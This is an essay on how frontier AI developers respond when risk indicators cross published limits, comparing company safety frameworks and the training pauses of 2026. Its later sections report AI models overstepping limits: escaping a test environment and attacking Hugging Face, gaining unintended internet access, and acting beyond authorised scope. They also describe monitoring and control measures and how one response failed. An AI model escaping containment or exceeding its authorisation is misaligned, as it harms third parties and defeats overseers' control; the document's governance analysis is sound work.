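# Automatic versus discretionary responses when an AI risk indicator crosses its limit

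## What can happen after a risk limit is crossed

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Many have also published a policy, known as a frontier safety framework, which lists the capabilities they watch for, the limits they have set on them and the safeguards they will require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve of these policies. Under any of them, when a model crosses a limit, either the company has already settled the consequence or somebody has to decide it then. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, touches on this choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly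 on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Nuclear plant operators, banks and Space Shuttle managers faced versions of this choice long before AI developers did.

A *key risk indicator* is a measurement used as a proxy for a risk. Nobody can directly measure how likely a model is to help criminals shut down a hospital, so developers measure something related, such as the share of hacking exercises the model can solve. The *limit* is the value that the organisation has said in advance the indicator must not pass. A *breach* is the recorded finding that the indicator has crossed the limit. A score can sit above its limit in a spreadsheet for days before anyone declares a breach, and the score has no consequences until then.

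A *pre-committed response*, or automatic response, is a consequence that the organisation set before the breach and that takes effect without a new decision. *Discretionary escalation* means referring the breach to a more senior person or body, who decides what to do, if anything.

### One breach, handled twice

In an invented example, a company plans to release a new model. Two weeks before the release date, its evaluation team finishes the last round of cyber tests, 200 exercises in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. The model solves 128 of them, or 64 per cent. The company's limit, published a year earlier, is 60 per cent.

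Suppose first that the company has an automatic rule. If a model scores above 60 per cent in the last test round, the release stops and the company notifies the board of directors the same day. The head of evaluations signs off a score above the limit at noon. The release team then takes the launch off the calendar without anyone asking whether the company should pause. The directors receive a one-page notice, and the chief executive finds out at the same time.

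People still make decisions when the response is automatic. A year earlier, somebody set the limit at 60 rather than 50 or 70 and chose a pause as the consequence. At noon, the head of evaluations signed off on the result when she could have ordered another round of testing. The directors must decide whether to do anything further in response to the notice. Somebody must also eventually decide whether the model can be released, because the rule that stops a release does not restart it.

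Suppose the company has the same limit and gets the same score, but has set no fixed consequence. The head of evaluations sends the chief executive a memo with the result and some options: postpone, release to a small group of vetted customers, or release on schedule with closer monitoring. The chief executive reads it on Tuesday, asks the head of security for a second opinion, and talks to the sales director, who has customers waiting. She may postpone the release, and if she is cautious, she might hold the model back for longer than any rule would have required. But if she is still undecided on the second Sunday, the company releases the model on Monday as scheduled.

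The automatic rule and the memo can lead to the same result, but they differ in what happens when nobody acts. The automatic rule pauses the release unless someone who wants it acts to get it, while the memo lets the release go ahead unless someone who wants a pause acts within two weeks, against a date that the whole company has been working towards.

A response can also fall between fully automatic and fully discretionary. The company could notify the board automatically and leave the pause to the chief executive. It could give her 48 hours to decide, after which the release stops. It could restrict access automatically and leave a full stop to judgment. Or it could adopt *presumptive escalation*, in which the consequence takes effect unless a named person overrides it in writing. It therefore helps to ask whether each step is automatic or discretionary, rather than the response as a whole.

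### Five places where judgment can sit

After a risk limit is crossed, people may have discretion at five steps: declaring the breach, applying the consequence, overriding it, changing the limit, and allowing work to resume. Removing discretion from one step may just move it to another.

Declaring a breach can require judgement. In the invented case, the model solved 128 of 200 exercises against a limit of 120. If the exercises are independent draws from a larger pool, the standard error of the score is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 200), about 3.4 percentage points. A model with a true success rate of 64 per cent would score at or below the limit on roughly one in eight such sets. The head of evaluations could defend a second round on that ground alone, and she could also defend a harsher test. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which adapts risk management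 from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, proposes that tests estimate the upper bound of a model's abilities, with as much effort to draw them out as an attacker would make. With better tools and more computing time, the same model might score 70 per cent.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers reported in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. Whether "cannot rule out" counts as a breach depends on how the company worded its promise. A company that promised to act once a model has crossed the limit can carry on, but one that promised to act unless it can show that the model is below the limit has to stop.

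An automatic pause still depends on someone's judgment if its limit is vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies define their thresholds in terms like "meaningful uplift", meaning a real increase in what a malicious user could achieve, without specifying how much is meaningful. If a pause is attached to such a limit, whoever decides whether the uplift is meaningful also decides whether to pause.

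It also matters who may make the finding that triggers a response. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a single project to build artificial general intelligence under a board with legal powers from the US Congress. Any staff member who feared an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a short initial halt through a single contact person, the only intermediary needed.

Applying the consequence takes judgment when the rule doesn't define its scope. A "pause" might cover the public release, use of the model by the company's own engineers, or all further training. In the invented case, the company takes the launch off the calendar, but its engineers can keep using the model unless the rule covers them too. It also matters who carries out the pause and whether that person reports to someone who wants the launch. One way to avoid these problems is to require approval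 before a model can advance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each new stage of use, so an unfinished review should leave the model where it is, though the review itself requires judgment.

An *override* is a decision, made after a breach, not to apply the fixed consequence. The chief executive might sign one on the ninth day because she thinks the exercises are easier than real networks, and she might be right. A *waiver* is formal permission, given in advance, to proceed without meeting a rule. If the company's rules required the last test round, a manager could waive it for this model in the spring, and nobody would record a breach, whereas an override follows a breach that has been recorded.

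Changing the limit can have the same effect as an override. Suppose the board meets on the tenth day and raises the limit from 60 to 70 per cent. The score is then no longer in breach, and the release goes ahead on Monday without anyone breaking the rules.

A company's board may have good reasons to revise a limit. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, describes a dilemma for the Forum's members, which are large AI developers, when they choose a baseline for measuring risk. They can fix the baseline permanently at some date, which is consistent but handicaps a careful company if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Or they can count only the risk that a new model adds to what is already available. This baseline adjusts as the world changes, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add a small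 amount of risk and the total keeps growing although none of them crosses a limit. Campos and colleagues want developers to revise thresholds when testing during training turns up something significant.

A risk limit that nobody can change is probably a bad one, but changes made between a breach and a launch date are suspicious. Outsiders have trouble spotting these changes. Stelling and colleagues found companies that had loosened their published commitments without explaining why. They point out that without a log of changes and reasons, an observer cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitments.

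The last step is allowing work to resume. A *release condition* is what somebody must show before stopped work may restart, and it can be as firm or as loose as the limit itself. The invented company might require a new test score under 60 per cent, or it might require the chief executive to feel comfortable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that, before training resumes, technical teams present the board with a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence that continuing would not pose intolerable risks. It would also require more senior sign-off for longer pauses. This guards against a junior employee freezing the project for months, but it means that a pause can lapse if senior people decline to extend it.

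In November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to work on its next model, with a loose condition for ending it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January, so the condition is the company's own satisfaction. That may be reasonable for a delay the company chose, but the same condition on an automatic pause would let management end the pause the day it began.

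### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

The invented case has so far left out the company's safeguards. A high hacking score is less alarming if thieves cannot steal the model and users cannot get it to attack anyone. Campos and colleagues build their proposal around this point, defining *key control indicators* alongside risk indicators. These are measurements that stand in for how well the safeguards work. They could include the number of times a month that users get past the model's refusals, or a security level that grades how hard the model is to steal.

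The two kinds of indicator come in pairs, and the developer derives each pair in roughly this way:

1. It sets a risk tolerance, the greatest amount of risk it will accept, preferably as a probability and a severity per year.
2. It writes out step-by-step scenarios leading from a model's abilities to real harm, and estimates how likely each step is. Experts might judge, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to master to raise by ten percentage points a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large listed American company.
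3. It uses these scenarios to choose a threshold for the risk indicator and the level of control that would keep the risk inside the tolerance once the model passes that threshold.

Their illustration, which they label fictional, uses Cybench, a published set of hacking exercises. If a model reaches 60 per cent on Cybench, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent. Any two of the three quantities determine the third, so the risk tolerance and the model's score together determine the minimum level of control.

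Campos and colleagues say a developer that cannot reach the required control level must pause development until it can. They make no exception for commercial circumstances.

If the invented company's limit also requires security level 3, a score of 64 per cent does not by itself stop any work. If the company already has level 3 in place, the release can proceed, provided its other safeguards pass. If it has only level 2, it must pause development as well as the launch. Under the preset condition, work resumes when the control indicator reaches its threshold. The company therefore has little discretion over whether to pause, but it must still judge whether the measurements are right.

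A developer cannot build level 3 security in two weeks. Campos and colleagues note that robust containment takes a long time to put in place, and they recommend doing most of the risk work before the final training run starts. Developers can use scaling laws, the regular relationships between computing power and a model's performance, to forecast which thresholds the next model will probably cross and prepare safeguards in time. Campos and colleagues add that doing this work early avoids commercial pressure to compromise on safety to meet a release date. On this view, the invented company made its mistake many months before the test, when it could have forecast the 64 per cent result.

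The authors acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a given control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. The link from 60 per cent to level 3 to a 1 per cent chance illustrates what a derivation would yield, but no developer has yet derived one to that standard. Stelling and colleagues gave none of the twelve companies more than 10 per cent for numerical targets on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for "jailbreaks", the prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Where a control threshold has no number, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum describes that judgment as combining the capability tests, the expected effect of the safeguards and society's ability to withstand the harm, which leaves a lot of room for discretion.

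The best argument for leaving the response to people at the time is that the limit may be a rough guess. If it is, enforcing it automatically will sometimes stop a harmless model, and may also let a dangerous one through because it scored just under the limit. The argument for an automatic response is that, even if the limit is rough, people two weeks from a launch are likely to judge worse than they did a year earlier, when they had nothing at stake. Both arguments could be right, in which case the choice depends on whether the rough limit or the late judgment would cause larger errors for the indicator in question.

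### When stopping is expensive

If the invented company had no customers waiting and no rivals, the memo would probably work as well as the rule, because the company would lose little by pausing and the chief executive would have no strong reason to refuse. The more the company would lose, the more reason the chief executive would have to refuse, and the less well the memo would work compared with the rule.

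Delays are a serious setback for AI developers. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* relays Amodei's point that six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and that no safety or security incident had prompted the postponement. Anthropic's managers chose to pause, so discretion can lead to a pause even when delay is damaging. But they also chose when to pause, before training had begun. The hypothetical chief executive can't choose when her limit is crossed. It happens two weeks before the launch, and the score is only four points over a limit that she can plausibly call arbitrary.

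After a limit is crossed, the person deciding how to respond has reasons to doubt the test, raise the limit or sign an override, and each of them might persuade an honest person. AI developers, like reactor operators and banks, have to work out which arrangement for responding still works when stopping is expensive.

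## What AI developers have promised to do at a limit

Most frontier safety frameworks follow a pattern that Holden Karnofsky laid out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay the model if it needs more time to build them. One of his examples was a model that could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure ordinary customers couldn't get that help. People who disagreed about how soon such a model would arrive could still make the same promise, because nobody had to do anything expensive until it did.

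The pre-committed part of the response is the delay in releasing a model until its safeguards are ready, because a company that promises only safeguards can release the model first and finish them afterwards. Anthropic promised this delay in 2023, before the other large developers had published frameworks, and has since withdrawn most of that promise.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

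According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each matched to a level of model capability. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic kept this pledge through the next three versions of its policy, but it loosened the rules for deciding when a model had reached a threshold. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company turned its threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help into a "checkpoint". Crossing it would now prompt further testing and faster preparation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the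 ability, at the level it first chose, did not justify those safeguards. Critics of automatic rules often complain that they trigger unwarranted responses, and here that complaint may well have been right.

In the same revision, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. Its staff now had to make a case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

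Anthropic (2026), on the web page where it logs these revisions, also admitted to small breaches of its own rules in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The company said the extra days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The delay probably did no harm, but it was identifiable as a breach only because the rule set a numerical deadline. A breach is harder to identify when a rule asks the company to judge whether a model is sufficiently far from a threshold.

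In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security requirement shortly before it had to meet it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but no longer required ASL-3 security, the next level up, to hold against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for a new model. It justified the narrower requirement by reasoning that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. Outsiders can follow this reasoning, but cannot tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion if no model had been awaiting release.

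By February 2026, Anthropic was having trouble judging whether its models had crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it had promised one for every model clearly stronger than the previous Opus, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

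Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole structure of the earlier policy and dropped the company's promise to hold its own models to an acceptable level of risk regardless of what its competitors did. The new version distinguishes between what Anthropic plans to do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

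Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", and prefers to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe, whatever controls that requires.

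Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the new version in a list of complaints about Anthropic, saying it abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply, which cited the company's support for California's AI safety law, its aggressive filters on biological questions, and its delay of the Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced the company's hand in several cases. Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but they don't answer Calvin's objection, which is about what the company has committed to do in the future.

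The collective argument is serious, but Anthropic could have accepted it and still kept a pause as the default, by promising to stop unless it had evidence that a careless rival was about to overtake it. It also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The policy it adopted instead puts the burden of proof on the case for pausing.

### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. It contains two promises to delay, both concerning models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning they have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

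Anthropic would consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brought a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, the combined gain would be ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The July revision added that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic says it is trying to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define precisely.

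Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It "will delay" development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a comparable model, or one on the way, can make such an argument. It will then delay until its precautions match theirs.

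Neither promise applies if a close rival is careless or if Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. Anthropic writes that in many cases it will lack the information to know which scenario it is in. A delay that begins because Anthropic is ahead can also use up its lead, so a long enough pause would end even if the safety argument weren't ready. Outside these cases Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which it could do without a policy.

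The firmer commitments are about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with a reasoned judgment on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted Risk Reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve a report in advance only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds comparatively little danger given its rivals' models.

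Anthropic declared this threshold met in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. It is unclear how many duties the declaration triggers, because most of them apply to a highly capable model. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company has activated part of the policy.

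The finding may also have come late. Five days before the filing, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold at the time. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the review and kept the right to redact non-public information.

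Anthropic is now considering rules on the pace of AI development as well as on individual models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan to publish a policy on that pace. Scripps News reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. That wait doesn't depend on a score, so it begins without anyone declaring a breach.

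### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In each area, the company rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate attacks on reasonably well defended targets, while a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

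Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High must have adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical must also have them during development, because it could do damage before release. OpenAI had not specified the Critical safeguards when it wrote the framework, and it committed to "halt further development" until it had. This is close to an automatic stop, but OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt, so it partly controls when development can resume.

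An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. People who want the work to continue have a lot of influence over whether there is a Critical finding, which an outsider would expect to stop work.

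OpenAI also left itself an exception for competition. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, because OpenAI has to justify loosening a requirement, whereas Anthropic has to establish that its promise to delay applies. But OpenAI still assesses for itself whether it has met them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, finds its structure more sensible than the old one's but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment",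 because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that they work.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, the top level of its scale, in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It treated this doubt as a reason to act, and the restrictions that followed were among several pauses that year. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it linked Astra with a separate incident in which its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI would rewrite its safety framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems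 the company was building.

With the announcement, OpenAI introduced a rule requiring it to monitor every token (the fragments of text a model processes) whenever it applies reinforcement learning (training by reward) to models at or above the capability of its Sol model. The monitor is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing bill. The trigger is fairly clear, since the company only has to compare a new model with one it already has. But Constantin writes that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The new rule would fail in the same way if the company again underestimated a model.

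The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which made those estimates, at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The company says that research leaders for each kind of risk all report to its head of safety.

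It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the rewritten framework. The latest version that can be identified with confidence is from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) described that version in May as the foundation of its approach, when it issued a separate document on complying with Californian and European law.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers' policies are best known in versions from 2025, which the companies may since have revised.

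Google DeepMind tests for Critical Capability Levels and sets an "alert threshold" below each one, so that a warning should come before the model is dangerous. When a model reaches that threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which internal councils review. If existing safeguards are not enough, the plan "may involve" pausing deployment or further development. The company has therefore committed to the warning in advance but kept discretion over whether to pause.

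Meta's commitment was worded more firmly. If a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, and the company can't reduce the risk, it "will" stop development. If a model would only give significant help towards such a catastrophe, Meta won't release it until the risk comes down. But the word "uniquely" greatly narrows the promise to stop development, because a model that helps build a weapon does not uniquely enable it if a rival's model would help just as much.

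xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came nearest to a mechanical trigger. In August 2025 it set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with chemical weapons, and it must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a published test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with the test results can check either number. A model that lies in 49 per cent of the tests passes, however, and xAI gave no derivation linking either figure to a level of risk.

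Both numbers also measure how the model behaves once its safeguards are on. They are closer to control indicators than to risk indicators, because a model could become far better at designing a weapon without either score changing. xAI said it won't deploy a model that fails, but it did not set a deadline, require notice to the board or specify a test for resuming, so management decides what to do next. xAI separately described shutting a system down temporarily if continued operation would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe, which someone would have to judge at the time.

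| Developer and version | Trigger | Stated consequence | Who decides | Who is told | What allows an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research; only the last can bring a promised delay | "will delay" if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust after the decision; the public through Risk Reports | Loss of the lead; otherwise the company "would strongly consider" pausing |
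| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability in three areas | Safeguards before release at High; "halt" at Critical until a standard exists | Chief executive or delegate, on advice | Board committee, through its oversight | "may adjust" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Alert threshold below a Critical Capability Level | Response plan "may involve" a hold | Internal governance councils | The company will "aim to" inform governments of serious unmitigated risks | Adoption "may depend" on whether other developers do the same |
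| Meta, February 2025 | High or Critical risk that remains after safeguards | "will" stop development at Critical; no release at High | Senior leaders, after a central review | No outside recipient named | A model is Critical only if it "uniquely" enables the harm |
| xAI, August 2025 | 1 in 20 restricted queries answered, or half of MASK answers dishonest | Model fails the condition for deployment | "Risk owners" whom the company "intends to" appoint | Law enforcement, if there is an imminent threat | Wider functions for trusted users |

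Four of the five companies refer to their rivals in their commitments. Each has a reasonable case for doing so, but a company that relaxes its commitments because a competitor has released something careless can give its other competitors the same reason to relax theirs.

### How twelve frameworks score

In a comparison published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria based on the framework that Campos and colleagues proposed. They give a supporting quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. They found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the whole industry.

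Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8. The median was 18. The benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so developers could close much of the gap by adopting practices that at least one of their peers already follows. Anthropic's score dates from before version 3.0, when the company still had its pledge to pause.

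The benchmark includes the promise to pause that Campos and colleagues call for. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies instead use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for steps as serious as a pause, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders have little to compare a revised policy with.

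Anthropic's change log partly answers the complaint about unexplained revisions. Readers can see that an automatic trigger became a checkpoint and that the security standard stopped covering certain insiders. But the entry for version 3.0, the largest change, is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate announcement.

Few developers have an independent person in a position to object. Only Anthropic describes in detail something like an executive risk officer, and it scored 75 per cent on that measure against a median of zero. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit.

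Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written policies, and they caution that conduct may differ. A developer with a vague policy might stop at once after an alarming test result, even if one with a precise policy did not. They also accept that discretion may be sensible while the science is this uncertain. But it leaves outsiders, such as regulators, unable to tell in advance from most of the twelve policies whether a company would stop at a given test result.

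## What triggered the AI training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed work on their most capable models more than once in 2026. Only OpenAI's August hold on Astra began because test results had reached a limit the company had already published. The others began after an incident or after managers judged that a model or its safeguards weren't ready. For each stop, the useful facts are whether the company had set a limit and fixed the consequence, who decided, how long the stop lasted, who heard about it, and what had to be true before work could resume.

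Both companies had held a model back earlier in the year. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had taken an internal model offline to build new safeguards after the model misbehaved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the pause and the candid report, but warned that a developer who keeps patching individual failures leaves their cause in place. At Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company a good part of its several-month lead, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches.

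### The August hold on Astra

OpenAI tested Astra over a few days in early August and concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. It announced this within a day, on 7 August. The Critical limit had existed for years, but OpenAI's previous models, including Sol, had rated only High.

The required response was less clear. In its framework, OpenAI had promised a halt, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI listed stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's files, and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them. The halt was to last only until OpenAI wrote its standard for Critical safeguards, so it could become a partial pause almost at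 once, and a reader of the framework could not have predicted how much work would stop.

The condition for resuming work was firmer, as each piece of work could restart once it had moved to an environment that met the new controls. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number were still waiting and that it was moving safety and alignment research first. The condition resembles the pairing of risk and control indicators that Campos and colleagues recommend, since the required controls rose with the model's ability. OpenAI wrote and checked the controls itself, although it also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model's capabilities.

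The hold delayed Astra's release only briefly. OpenAI rated the model Critical outright on 1 September, and AFP reported that its release to selected customers began two days later.

### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

OpenAI's other pause that summer followed the July attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models also attacked four services that the company has not named. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could run code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

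OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It announced this on 18 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the July incident and the early evidence about Astra.

No published limit required this pause. The framework bases its consequences on a model's capabilities, but the July incident was a failure of containment. OpenAI could have set a limit on such failures, for instance by promising to stop all similar work after any escape from a test. Without one, its managers had to choose which work to stop and for how long.

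OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, until smaller runs and tests could provide "more evidence of alignment". It did not specify how much evidence would be enough. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the date the hold ended.

The August announcement did include one response fixed in advance. If the new monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) describes this as an automatic pause, but in OpenAI's own description people have to carry it out.

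### The September halt

That difference mattered on 20 September, when an agent in a training run gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a member of staff began reviewing it three minutes later, according to the Indian magazine Business Today. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff were then unsure whether to stop it by hand, and did so two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

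Two and a half hours is five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI had allowed in August. Either the alert did not get the priority that triggers the 30-minute deadline, or the staff missed the deadline. The monitor had worked and someone was watching, so the failure was in the response that OpenAI thought it had settled beforehand. Nobody had made clear who should act if the automatic stop did not work.

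The delay would not have mattered in every case. OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment. Business Today reports that the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A response as slow as September's would still have left over 27 hours to stop them. But this was OpenAI's own test on a single recorded attack, and a faster attack would leave less time to sort out confusion.

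After the September incident, OpenAI paused tests and training in which its most advanced models could use outside tools. According to Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026), work would resume only when OpenAI was satisfied that it had closed the gap and further security tests had found no similar problem. The run that caused the incident would never restart, and OpenAI would begin a new one with additional safety changes.

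This condition partly answers Mowshowitz's objection to patching, because OpenAI had to look for similar faults as well as fix the one it had found. But OpenAI ran the tests and decided what counted as similar. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider, a Russian news site, so the halt lasted at most eleven days. The restriction outlasted the halt, and by November OpenAI was describing training without live internet access as its standard approach.

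### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's framework does not cover whether a model stays within its authorised scope, so it did not require the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. On 18 November, OpenAI was still citing the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The hold lasted longer than any that the company's written thresholds had required. Because it was discretionary, outsiders could not tell how far the model had fallen short or how much it had to improve.

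### Anthropic's summer suspension

Anthropic announced its own pause about two weeks after OpenAI's. Nolan reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a narrower pause, covering its external cyber evaluations and the riskier of its reinforcement learning environments.

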